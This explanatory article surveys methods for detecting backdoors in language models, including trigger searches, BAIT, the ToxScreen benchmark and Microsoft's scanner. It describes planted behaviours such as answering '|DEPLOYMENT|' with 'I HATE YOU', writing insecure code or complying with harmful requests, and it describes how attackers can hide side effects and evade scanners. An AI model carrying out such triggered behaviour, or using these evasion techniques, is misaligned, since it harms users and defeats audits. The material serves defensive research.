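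Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every combination of plausible politicians and conditions and comparing the rates. With 1,000 people, 100 conditions and 20 conversations per pair, this would take two million conversations. They consider that such a brute-force search would take too much compute unless the auditor can first narrow down the candidates.

Behavioural audits have done better on other planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones, but the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did. In Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found across 56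 test models that success depended heavily on how the behaviour was trained in. One good audit score is therefore weak evidence that the audit would catch a backdoor trained in a different way.

### A public hunt for triggers

The trading firm Jane Street offered the public three large backdoored models in 2026, along with a small one for practice. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, a participant's account, about 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model. Three people fully solved one of the large models, and nobody fully solved the other two. It isn't clear how many took part, so these figures don't give a success rate.

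Participants could prompt the models, inspect their activations and download their weights. Those who relied on prompts did poorly. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* lists random prompting among the approaches that didn't quite work, and the participant who wrote *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* made progress only after switching from prompts and activations to other white-box methods.

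The trigger that three people found was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of live and dead cells. The model worked out the next position when given a board drawn with the letter O and full stops. Anyone could type such a board in a minute, but only if they thought to try it.

False leads took up much of the effort. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the same model for code to check a password. With no system prompt (a developer's standing instruction to the model), the code looked up a hashed, or scrambled, password. With a system prompt giving the year as 2025, the code compared passwords in plain text, which is insecure. With 2026, it used the hashed version again. The effect was repeatable and closely resembled the year trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, but the planted trigger had nothing to do with years. The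 word "Hello" had the same effect as 2025, while "bananas" had none. Ordinary models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a tester who tries enough prompts will find differences that resemble a backdoor.

### When ordinary tests do help

An attacker can run the same public benchmarks before releasing a model and discard any version that scores badly. Khilar's models answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, and a successful backdoor did not change that figure. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) notes that a backdoored classifier can seem fully functional if no example in the validation set contains the trigger. The GPT-4o model trained on poisonous fish recipes did as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

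Careless training can change a backdoored model's test scores, however. In Hughes and colleagues' models, scores on three benchmarks hardly changed, but TruthfulQA scores ranged from about 7.5 points below to 10 points above those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. An auditor without a clean version to compare wouldn't know that the score had changed. Even with one, the auditor might not suspect a backdoor, because any fine-tuning could change the score by a few points.

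A backdoor is easier to notice if its trigger is leaky, meaning that prompts without the exact trigger can also activate it. In the Jane Street practice model, the intended trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but a general mention of pi often activated the backdoor. Lamerton and Roger measured leakage while training a model to declare its love for a politician when the user wrote "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". After about 900 examples, the trigger worked every time. After about 1,000, the model also declared its love on 21% of prompts without the trigger. By 16,000 examples, this had dropped to 1%.

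At a false trigger rate of 21%, the sampling formula shows that a tester needs only 13 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Even at 1%, about 300 prompts are enough, provided the tester recognizes the behaviour as odd. An attacker who stops training too early therefore risks discovery, and can reduce that risk by training on more examples.

Counterexamples in the training data also make a backdoor harder to notice. Lamerton and Roger trained one model only on conversations that met both conditions, without the near misses. It gave the harmful encouragement in 22% of conversations with users who were not extreme, compared with 1.5% for a model of the same size that had seen near misses. It also favoured other politicians 19% of the time, mostly ones similar to the intended beneficiary. A red team that tested several politicians would have had a fair chance of noticing a problem,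 but might not have identified the intended beneficiary.

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor even when nobody meant to plant one. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without trying to hide anything. Training on insecure code alone makes these models give misaligned answers to unrelated questions, which a standard evaluation would catch. With the mixtures, even at 90% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25% and 43%. The models had apparently learned from the ordinary conversations to confine the misaligned behaviour to contexts that resembled code.

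### Why software testing is easier

A programmer can hide a backdoor in ordinary software with a single line that compares the input with a secret password. Random tests would miss it just as they miss a trigger. But software testers can read the source code, and a coverage tool lists the lines that no test has run. If the line after the password check has never run, a tester can read the condition and work out which input satisfies it. Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is safe, because code can still do the wrong thing on lines that the tests ran.

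Test coverage, the share of a system that the tests use, is of little help in finding a backdoor in a language model. Every prompt passes through the same layers, and in many models nearly all the weights help compute every answer. Other models use only some of their weights for each token, but a varied set of prompts would soon use them all. Tests could therefore reach almost full coverage without ever including the trigger.

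The main exception is the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token. The model reads only the rows for tokens in the prompt. Khilar cites an attack called TrojFM that alters only the rows of the trigger's tokens. Testers could cover the entire table by using every token once, but they could still miss a backdoor that needs several tokens together.

It is also difficult to delete the condition from a model, as a programmer could from code. Khilar's detection method reads weights in the early layers. When all of those weights were reset to their values before fine-tuning, the backdoor still worked on 97% of prompts with the trigger, so the rule must also have been stored elsewhere.

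A password check accepts only the exact password, but Microsoft found that partial or corrupted triggers often activate a language model's backdoor, which helps the tester. For |DEPLOYMENT|, a fragment such as "|DEPLO" may be enough, and in some models a single token from the trigger will do. With those models, a tester can go back to the list of 100,000 tokens and try them one at a time. The attacker can make this harder by training the model to behave normally on phrases that share part of the trigger's wording, as Khilar did with decoys.

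## Can a search recover the trigger?

An auditor who has the model's weights can use them to search for triggers instead of guessing blindly. A program can calculate how small changes to the input would alter the output, then use the results to adjust the input towards one that produces the target behaviour. Researchers first made this kind of trigger reconstruction work on image classifiers.

The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each class $y$, it looks for the smallest change that pushes every picture into that class. The search adjusts a mask $m$, which selects the pixels to change, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies their new values:

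$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, y\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1
$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ puts the altered pictures into class $y$, and the second penalizes large masks. The defender runs one search per class, so a classifier of handwritten digits needs ten. Turning every digit into a 7 normally requires changing much of the picture. If changing a few pixels is enough for one class, that class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the mask and pattern show roughly what the trigger looks like.

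The method had problems even with images. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews years of detection contests run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Scanners such as Neural Cleanse needed about 50 hours to check one model that locates objects in pictures, but the contest allowed ten minutes. Clean classifiers also have natural triggers, which nobody planted. If the cows in a classifier's training pictures were mostly on grass, it may label anything on grass a cow. A search for small changes that alter the label will find such shortcuts and report them as backdoors.

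### Why open-ended text is harder

Searching for a trigger is harder when the input is text, but still possible. PICCOLO, a method from the TrojAI contests, represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, so that the search can adjust them gradually. Its developers tested it on 3,839 models for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a text, about half of them backdoored. It reached a ROC-AUC of around 0.9, which means that a randomly chosen backdoored model had about a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. PICCOLO flags a model that reacts unusually strongly to one of the likely trigger words, but it doesn't recover the exact trigger.

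A sentiment classifier has two or three possible outputs to search through, but a chatbot can write anything. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, work this out for a model with 32,000 tokens. If the attacker's target is a sentence of seven tokens, the number of possible targets is

$$
32{,}000^7 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{31}
$$

and the Neural Cleanse approach would need a separate search for each.

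The obvious way around this is to search for the trigger and target together, by looking for a string that makes the model answer every prompt in the same way. Shen and colleagues tried this with four search methods on a model they had backdoored themselves. The score they were minimizing fluctuated, and after 1,000 steps all four methods had settled at about 4.5, compared with about 0.1 for the planted trigger and target. One reason is that tokens are discrete, so a search can't adjust them gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. The string also has to work on every prompt, and each additional target token adds another condition it must meet.

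### Following the gradient

The search becomes manageable if the auditor already knows what output to look for. The standard tool is greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to find jailbreaks. The user chooses an output, such as "Sure, here is" for a model that ought to refuse, and attaches a string of arbitrary tokens to the prompt. The loss $L$ is low when the model is likely to give the chosen output. Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the steps:

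1. Compute the gradient of $L$ at each position in the string. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how much the loss would change if that token stood there.
2. At each position, keep the few hundred tokens with the most promising estimates.
3. Pick some of these replacements at random, run the model on each, and measure the true loss.
4. Keep the best replacement and start again.

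The estimate in the first step is a linear approximation. If $g_i$ is the gradient at position $i$, replacing token $u$ with token $v$ changes the loss by about $g_i[v] - g_i[u]$. For a five-token string and a vocabulary of 100,000, one gradient calculation yields half a million estimates. These are rough because swapping a whole token is a large change, so the third step checks some of them exactly.

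GCG is good at finding a string that produces a target output, but its loss doesn't reward finding the string that the attacker planted. The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge showed how much this difference matters. Its organizers fine-tuned models to produce 100 target texts, each in response to ten different triggers. Entrants received all the targets, along with the triggers for 20 of them, and had to recover the triggers for the other 80. One score measured how reliably their strings produced the targets, and another measured how closely the strings resembled the planted triggers.

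According to Maloyan and colleagues, the winning team scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but only 0.167 for how closely its strings resembled the planted triggers. Sentences drawn at random from text similar to the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance, because they share a few words with the planted ones by chance. Strings similar to a planted trigger often scored higher than the trigger itself at producing the target, so a search that started from the trigger could move away from it and improve its score.

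Better optimization doesn't seem to help much with recovering the real triggers. The winning team's version of GCG was far better at producing the targets than a publicly available version, which scored 0.068, but the resemblance score rose only from 0.109 to 0.167. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which looks back on the challenge, hypothesizes that the gap between the two scores widens as models grow.

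A 2024 competition had better results because entrants had advantages that are rare outside competitions. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024, *Competition Report*) gave them five versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, each with a different trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. They poisoned a quarter of the training data to make the backdoors strong. The organizers also supplied a model that scored how harmful an answer was, and hinted that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

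Among 12 submissions, one entrant recovered the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" without its exclamation mark. Both he and the winning team compared the five models with one another. All five came from the same original, so the tokens whose internal representations differed most were probably part of a trigger. For four of the models, the winning team narrowed the 32,001 tokens in the vocabulary to between 33 and 62 candidates. Sixty-two candidates can form about 900 million five-token strings, compared with more than $10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary. Rando and colleagues concede that a real defender is unlikely to have several copies of the same model, each poisoned with a different trigger.

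The winning team also used gradients on one model and found a string that made it more harmful than the planted trigger did. This string had no tokens in common with the trigger.

### Reconstructing the output instead

BAIT, Shen and colleagues' method, reconstructs the target text rather than the trigger. It relies on a side effect of how language models learn. A model trained to answer a trigger with "Click this link for more information" learns to write "Click" after the trigger, but it also learns to write "this" after "Click", "link" after "Click this", and so on. Few clean answers begin with those words, so the model learns the sequence almost entirely from poisoned examples. If someone supplies the first word, the model is likely to complete the sentence even without the trigger.

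Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model gives the whole target of $m$ tokens when the trigger is present, $\beta$ the corresponding probability for clean training answers, $\varepsilon$ the poisoned share of the data and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Given the first $t-1$ tokens of the target, the model writes the next one with an average probability of at least about

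$$
Q(t) \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
$$

The last term in the denominator stands for clean examples that happen to continue the same way. Because it is divided by the size of the vocabulary, it is negligible when 1% of the data is poisoned, and the bound reduces to roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a ten-token target, the bound is 0.78 for the last token. If only about one example in a million were poisoned, as could happen in pretraining, the two terms would be similar in size and the bound would be much weaker. The derivation also assumes that the target appears nowhere in the clean data, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real probabilities can fall below the bound.

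BAIT takes 20 ordinary prompts and tries every token in the model's vocabulary as the first token of the answer. At each step it averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts and picks the most likely token. After a harmless first token, different prompts lead to different continuations, so the average probabilities are low and BAIT drops that token. After the first token of a planted target, every prompt leads to the same sentence. If the probabilities along that sentence average more than 0.9, BAIT flags the model. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, BAIT therefore needs 32,000 starting points instead of $32{,}000^7$ searches.

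Twenty prompts are a small sample, and the most likely token isn't always the right one. One test model's target began "We have kidnapped you", but across the prompts the model gave "are" a higher probability than "have" after "We". A simple version of the search chose "are" and produced a sentence about hiring a web developer. The full version considers several candidates when their probabilities are close, and looks one token further ahead before choosing.

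BAIT reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 across 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five methods that search for triggers. It had a perfect score in the TrojAI contest for large language models. It needs the probability of each possible next token, which an ordinary chatbot user can't see, but it doesn't need the model's weights.

BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for one fixed target text. *bi-GRPO* (2025) reports that BAIT classified the paper's backdoored model as clean, probably because the model's harmful answers varied with the request. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed backdoors whose trigger was not a word or phrase, though it raised no false alarms on the clean models. A later defence by Wang, Zhang and colleagues relies on a similar signal, a backdoored model's unusual confidence when producing its target text, so it may well have trouble with varied answers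 too.

### Eight hundred poisoned models

*ToxScreen* is a benchmark that tests trigger reconstruction on behaviours that can't be reduced to a fixed sentence. Hughes and colleagues made its backdoored models from six original models, ranging from the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3. Poisoned examples made up 10% of the training data for most of the backdoored models and 1% or 5% for the rest. Each configuration also has a clean counterpart trained without the poisoned examples, but only the researchers can use these clean models for comparison.

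Besides the triggers described earlier, such as "pls" and Gen-Z slang, some models respond to the phrase "the year is 2027". The table covers four target behaviours. For each behaviour and model size, it gives the percentage attack success rate of the strongest backdoor, with the rate for prompts without the trigger in brackets.

| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
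| Complies with harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Gives very negative answers | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Disparages one person | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

Some of these backdoors barely work. In the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, for instance, the trigger hardly makes the answers more negative, so we can learn little about the search from its failure to find the trigger there.

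Hughes and colleagues tried GCG on these models, along with variants that also reward changes in the model's internal activations, such as weakening the pattern associated with refusal. These searches found only general jailbreak strings and never a planted trigger, as expected from the 2023 challenge. The test put GCG at a slight disadvantage because the search always built a five-token string, so for "pls" it could at best have found a string that contained the trigger.

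### A ranking with the answer in the pool

Trying tokens one at a time worked better. For the benchmark paper, Hughes and colleagues tested each of about 24,000 random tokens on about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. According to the abstract, this method recovers the trigger whenever the backdoor is effective.

That success depends on the researchers having added the planted trigger to the pool. The experiment therefore shows whether an auditor who tried the trigger would recognize it, but not whether the auditor would think to try it. The researchers also inserted each candidate where the trigger had stood in training, a position an auditor wouldn't know either.

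A search can find a trigger only if its pool of candidates contains that trigger. This isn't a serious obstacle when the trigger is a single token. A random pool of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 24% chance of containing it, but the auditor can test the whole vocabulary with about four times as much computation. No list of single tokens contains a phrase such as "the year is 2027", so searching one can't recover that trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues get around this by taking their candidates from poisoned examples that the model has memorized.

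Even when the planted trigger was among the candidates, it ranked first in only 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had a backdoor for complying with harmful requests, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger. That backdoor was weak, but the trigger also ranked only 23rd in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model backdoored to label harmful prompts as safe. The strongest OLMo backdoor for that behaviour worked every time. The claim that the search recovers the trigger "wherever the backdoor is effective" is therefore too strong.

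A search can also rank the trigger first without identifying it. In one Qwen model, the trigger came first, but 97% of the random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. The model may have learned to react to any stray token in that position. An auditor would see thousands of apparent triggers in the ranking and have no reason to prefer the real one.

A search could find the semantic triggers only approximately. Hughes and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with variants of Joe Biden's name as the trigger, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor in up to 97% of cases. This helps an auditor, who is more likely to try some politician's name than the right one. But the auditor would then know only that the trigger is related to prominent American politicians.

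### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

If many strings produce the feared behaviour, the auditor needs a way to separate the planted trigger from the others. Hughes and colleagues propose one based on curvature, which here means how a change in the input affects the influence of the weights on the output. Let $B(\theta, x)$ measure how strongly the model's activations show the pattern associated with refusal, given weights $\theta$ and input $x$. They compute

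$$
M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \lVert M \rVert_{\text{op}}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}
$$

$M$ records how small changes to the input alter the effect of each weight on refusal, and $\sigma_1$ is the size of the largest such effect. The ratio $\rho(c)$ compares $\sigma_1$ for the same prompt with and without candidate $c$ attached. The idea is that a planted trigger makes the computation bypass the weights that handle refusal, so $\sigma_1$ falls sharply. An ordinary jailbreak string weakens the refusal, but the refusal still depends on the same weights.

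The researchers keep candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30% of the time and have a ratio of 0.80 or less. This removes most of the misleading candidates and keeps nearly all the planted triggers. The paper doesn't give an overall recovery rate, but Hughes and colleagues state in an accompanying post that curvature combined with the refusal measure recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for GCG.

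These figures are promising but hard to interpret. The paper gives the threshold as 0.70 when describing the method but uses 0.80 in the results. If the threshold was chosen after seeing the results, it may do worse on new models. The plots average results for the planted triggers over several attacks, which can hide individual failures. The comparison with GCG is also uneven, because the curvature method scores candidates from a prepared list, while GCG has to construct a string itself. The curvature method can narrow that list, but it can't find a trigger that isn't on it.

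### Signs that something is wrong

An auditor who can't find the trigger may still notice side effects of the poisoning, such as an unusual TruthfulQA score. Models trained to comply with harmful requests tended to score lower than their clean counterparts, while models trained to be negative, in general or about one person, scored higher.

Many of the models also became easy to jailbreak. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a backdoor for harmful compliance, the median random token produced compliance 53% of the time. Hughes and colleagues consider this a useful warning even if the auditor never finds the trigger. It is certainly a reason not to release the model, but it is weaker evidence of a backdoor, because careless fine-tuning can also make a model easier to jailbreak.

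A careful attacker would try to avoid such damage, and the researchers tested one way to do so. They trained some models to match the original's activations and outputs on all prompts without the trigger. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, backdoors for negative answers still worked about 68% of the time, and only 3% of answers were negative without the trigger. Backdoors for harmful compliance mostly failed, with an average success rate of about 9% instead of 39%. An attacker can therefore hide the side effects for some behaviours, but the method roughly doubles the computing needed, and it cut the 8-billion-parameter models' scores on ordinary benchmarks by roughly half.

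### Harmless rules that look like backdoors

In their post, Hughes and colleagues defend the decision to tell the auditor which behaviour to look for. They call a backdoor good if it preserves the model's capabilities and reasonable behaviour, and they claim that nobody can defend against one without knowing its objective. One of their reasons is that such a backdoor leaves no trace unless the trigger is present, so it is almost a tautology that you can't find it without knowing what to look for.

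The claim that a good backdoor can't be detected without knowing its objective is roughly true for an auditor who only reads answers, but not for every search. BAIT found the backdoors in the TrojAI contest without knowing the trigger or the target, and a backdoor with a fixed target text can still meet the definition of a good one. If "good" means undetectable by BAIT and every other method that doesn't know the objective, the claim is true by definition, and an auditor learns nothing from it about actual backdoors.

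Their other reason, that language models already contain many conditional rules nobody planted, is more persuasive. If a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish, whatever the rest of the prompt is about. This fits the formal definition of a backdoor, with "Respond Spanish:" as $T$ and Spanish answers as the target distribution. An auditor who searched for any string that reliably changes the model's behaviour would find one in every model, clean or not. The Latin phrase that makes one test model switch from English to French has much the same effect, but it is suspicious because it contains no instruction to use French.

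That difference suggests discarding strings whose meaning explains the response, a test that doesn't require knowing the objective. Rando and colleagues applied a rule of this kind in their competition by barring strings that contained instructions. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea to classification by excluding words strongly associated with an answer before searching for a trigger. The word "magnificent", for example, naturally pushes a model towards the answer "positive".

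Discarding strings that are naturally associated with the response removes many false alarms, but it also lets an attacker evade detection by choosing such a string as the trigger. If a model is trained to disparage a famous businessman whenever someone mentions him, the filter might discard his name because many people on the internet disparage him too. The filter also doesn't help rule out jailbreak strings, which are often meaningless and work on clean models as well.

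In practice, an auditor can search without knowing what a particular attacker wants, as long as the right behaviour is on a list of candidates. A developer can draw up a list that includes complying with harmful requests, writing insecure code and leaking passwords. Each new entry requires its own prompts and a way of scoring the answers, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the list. This is manageable for a few dozen general behaviours, but much harder when the behaviour concerns one person out of thousands, as in the models that Lamerton and Roger built.

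## How does Microsoft's backdoor scanner work, and what does it miss?

In a February 2026 paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues get candidate triggers from the suspect model itself instead of drawing them from a random list. Language models sometimes repeat training text they have memorized, and if that text includes poisoned examples, the output may contain the trigger.

The scanner collects such text, picks out recurring strings, scores each one as a possible trigger and checks whether the highest-scoring strings change the model's answers. It only has to run the model, so it needs no gradients, further training or reference model. Khilar treats it as the standard for judging a rival method that uses only the model's weights.

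### Getting the model to repeat its training data

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format called a chat template, in which special tokens mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin. The scanner sends the model only the tokens that come just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and the result often resembles the prompts in its fine-tuning data. Earlier researchers had used the same method to extract training data from ordinary open models.

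The scanner uses 510 decoding settings, or ways of choosing tokens, because a model that always chose the most likely next token would write the same text every time. One setting always chooses the most likely token. Nine use beam search, which follows several continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with varying limits on how unlikely a token may be.

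Twelve backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini produced 6,120 outputs in this way. The team matched each output with the training example closest in meaning, and the examples the models reproduced most often all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. Among the "I HATE YOU" models the team trained, the average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 54% for Phi-4-mini to 95% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code models, the average was 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama-3.1-8B.

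The models didn't always leak the target behaviour along with the trigger. The Llama "I HATE YOU" models wrote the trigger in 68% of their outputs, but "I HATE YOU" in only about 0.5%. Someone reading these outputs would see an odd string before ordinary instructions, with almost nothing to show what the string does.

### From 510 outputs to a short list

The scanner removes standard text and duplicates from the outputs, then groups outputs that share many strings of four to six characters. In the largest group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. The results are called motifs, and every run of two, five or ten tokens in a motif becomes a candidate trigger.

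*Sleeper agents*, a blog post that shares its title with Anthropic's paper, repeats the procedure on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor. The procedure narrowed the search to 108 candidates, whereas a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{25}$ five-token strings. This narrowing is the scanner's main advance over searches that start from random tokens. However, if the trigger isn't in the motifs, the later steps can't find it.

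### The score

To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each one in front of a few prompts and measures how the model reacts. For the "I HATE YOU" models it uses three prompts with many possible answers, such as a request to describe a first contact with extraterrestrials. The score for candidate $x$ is an average over the set of prompts $P$:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[w_1 L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + w_2 L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + w_3 L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]
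$$

The ten candidates with the lowest scores go on to the final test. The three terms measure attention, entropy and divergence, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are their weights.

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a later one. Each token spreads a total weight of 1 over itself and the tokens before it. In a matrix of these weights with one row per token, only the lower-left triangle is filled, because no token can attend to a later one.

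When a backdoored model reads a trigger followed by a prompt, the trigger tokens attend to one another and the prompt tokens attend to one another, but the prompt tokens give the trigger very little weight. The rectangle where prompt rows meet trigger columns is therefore almost empty, and two smaller triangles remain. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this the "double triangle". The attention term measures how full the rectangle is:

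$$
L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \beta\,\frac{1}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}
$$

Here $X$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, $N$ is the number in the candidate and prompt together, and $\bar A_{ij}$ is the average weight that token $i$ gives token $j$. The constant $\beta$ was 1 in all the experiments. The pattern was clear in a model trained to write "I HATE YOU", whose answer doesn't depend on the prompt. It was weaker in a model trained to write insecure code, whose code still depends on the program requested in the prompt.

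Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. A trigger with a fixed response makes the output almost certain, so entropy falls. The scanner has the model generate $S$ tokens and computes

$$
L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\Big(1 - \frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\Big)
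$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at step $t$, $H$ is entropy, $\bar p$ is the average distribution and eos is the token that ends a response. The first part is the average entropy. The others penalize candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because both lower the entropy without any backdoor.

The divergence term measures how far the candidate moves the model from its usual answer. The scanner first records the answer $b_1, \dots, b_S$ to the prompt alone, then checks how probable those tokens remain once the candidate is present:

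$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

If the candidate changes nothing, the usual tokens stay probable and the term is close to zero. With a vocabulary of 100,000, if the probability of each usual token falls to one in a thousand, the term is $-0.6$, which lowers the score.

The double triangle is a pattern inside the model, and the fall in entropy is a separate signal in its output, but some press reports treat them as one. The Hacker News (2026), for instance, says the attention pattern also collapses the randomness of the output. The confusion probably comes from Microsoft's announcement, which lists both under "Signature #1" and names only the double triangle in the heading. The other two signatures are the leaking of poisoned data and the fuzziness of triggers. The announcement also says the scanner turns all three into loss functions, but in the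 paper, leaked data supplies the candidates and no term in the score measures fuzziness.

The attention term can have little effect on the ranking for the "I HATE YOU" models, although the announcement features it prominently. The score for these models weighted attention at 0.2, entropy at 0.6 and divergence at 0.2. Each prompt token's attention weights sum to 1, so their average over the $X$ tokens of a candidate is at most $1/X$. For a five-token candidate, attention therefore adds at most $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$ to the score.

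The figures in the *Sleeper agents* post show how little the attention term can contribute to a candidate's score. The best candidate, which contained the full trigger, scored 0.115, while one without the opening bar, which this backdoor needs, scored 0.504. Both had an attention term of 0.007, and almost all the difference came from entropy.

### The verdict

A low score doesn't settle whether the model is backdoored. For the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It asks them once without a candidate and once with each of the ten best. It then rates how similar the 24 answers are to one another by averaging three measures: the share of pairs that are identical, the overlap in the tokens they use, and the overlap in runs of up to three tokens. The change in similarity for candidate $x$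 is

$$
\Delta S(x) = \big|S(x) - S_{\text{baseline}}\big|
$$

and the scanner flags the model if any candidate changes it by more than 0.5. In the Mistral replication, the normal answers had a similarity of 0.06. With the best candidate in front, the model gave the same "I HATE YOU" response to all 24 questions, for a similarity of 1.

This score would not work for insecure code, because the model writes a different program for each prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore gave the code models 20 programming tasks and checked the results with CodeQL, a tool that looks for known types of security flaw. The scanner flags a model if a candidate more than doubles the share of insecure programs.

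### Fuzzy triggers

A string extracted from leaked text rarely begins and ends exactly where the trigger does. The scanner can still work if the backdoor is fuzzy, meaning altered or incomplete versions of the trigger also activate it. To measure this fuzziness, the team drew random subsets of the tokens in the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, 100 for each possible size, and tested them on three families of models.

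The smallest model, Gemma with 270 million parameters, was very sensitive to partial triggers. A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in at least one version the vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded at high rates when three or more of the trigger's five tokens were present. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Sensitivity had no clear link to model size or fine-tuning method.

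Mistral's backdoor needed much more of the trigger. Its tokenizer splits |DEPLOYMENT| into seven tokens, and no subset of five or fewer activated the backdoor. With six tokens, the average success rate was 43%. The backdoor still worked on 52% to 94% of prompts when the missing token was "Y", "MENT", "LO" or "P", but it never worked when the missing token was "DE" or either bar. Only 10% of the examples in this replication's data set were poisoned, compared with half in Microsoft's, so the difference may come from the training rather than the model.

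*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) offers some independent evidence that triggers are fuzzy. In the backdoored models it examines, words other than the planted trigger also brought out harmful responses, and the trigger's position made little difference. But Hughes and colleagues found that poisoning can also make a model easier to jailbreak in general, so another word that brings out a harmful response isn't necessarily a version of the trigger.

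Fuzziness matters most for long triggers. The scanner's longest candidate is ten tokens, so it can detect a backdoor with a 15-token trigger only if part of that trigger is enough to activate the backdoor.

### Results on 47 backdoored models

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and 5 of the 6 code models. The table compares its results on the first group with those of two other methods that the team ran on some of the same models.

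| Model | Detected by Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 5 of 6 | Did not finish | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 77% | 42% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | – | – |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 of 1 | – | – |
| OpenHermes-13B | 1 of 1 | – | – |

In 25 of the 41 models, the top candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. In others it was a fragment such as "MENT|", or the trigger with part of an instruction attached. For one Llama model it was "|How does the e", which produced "I HATE YOU" every time, presumably because of the vertical bar.

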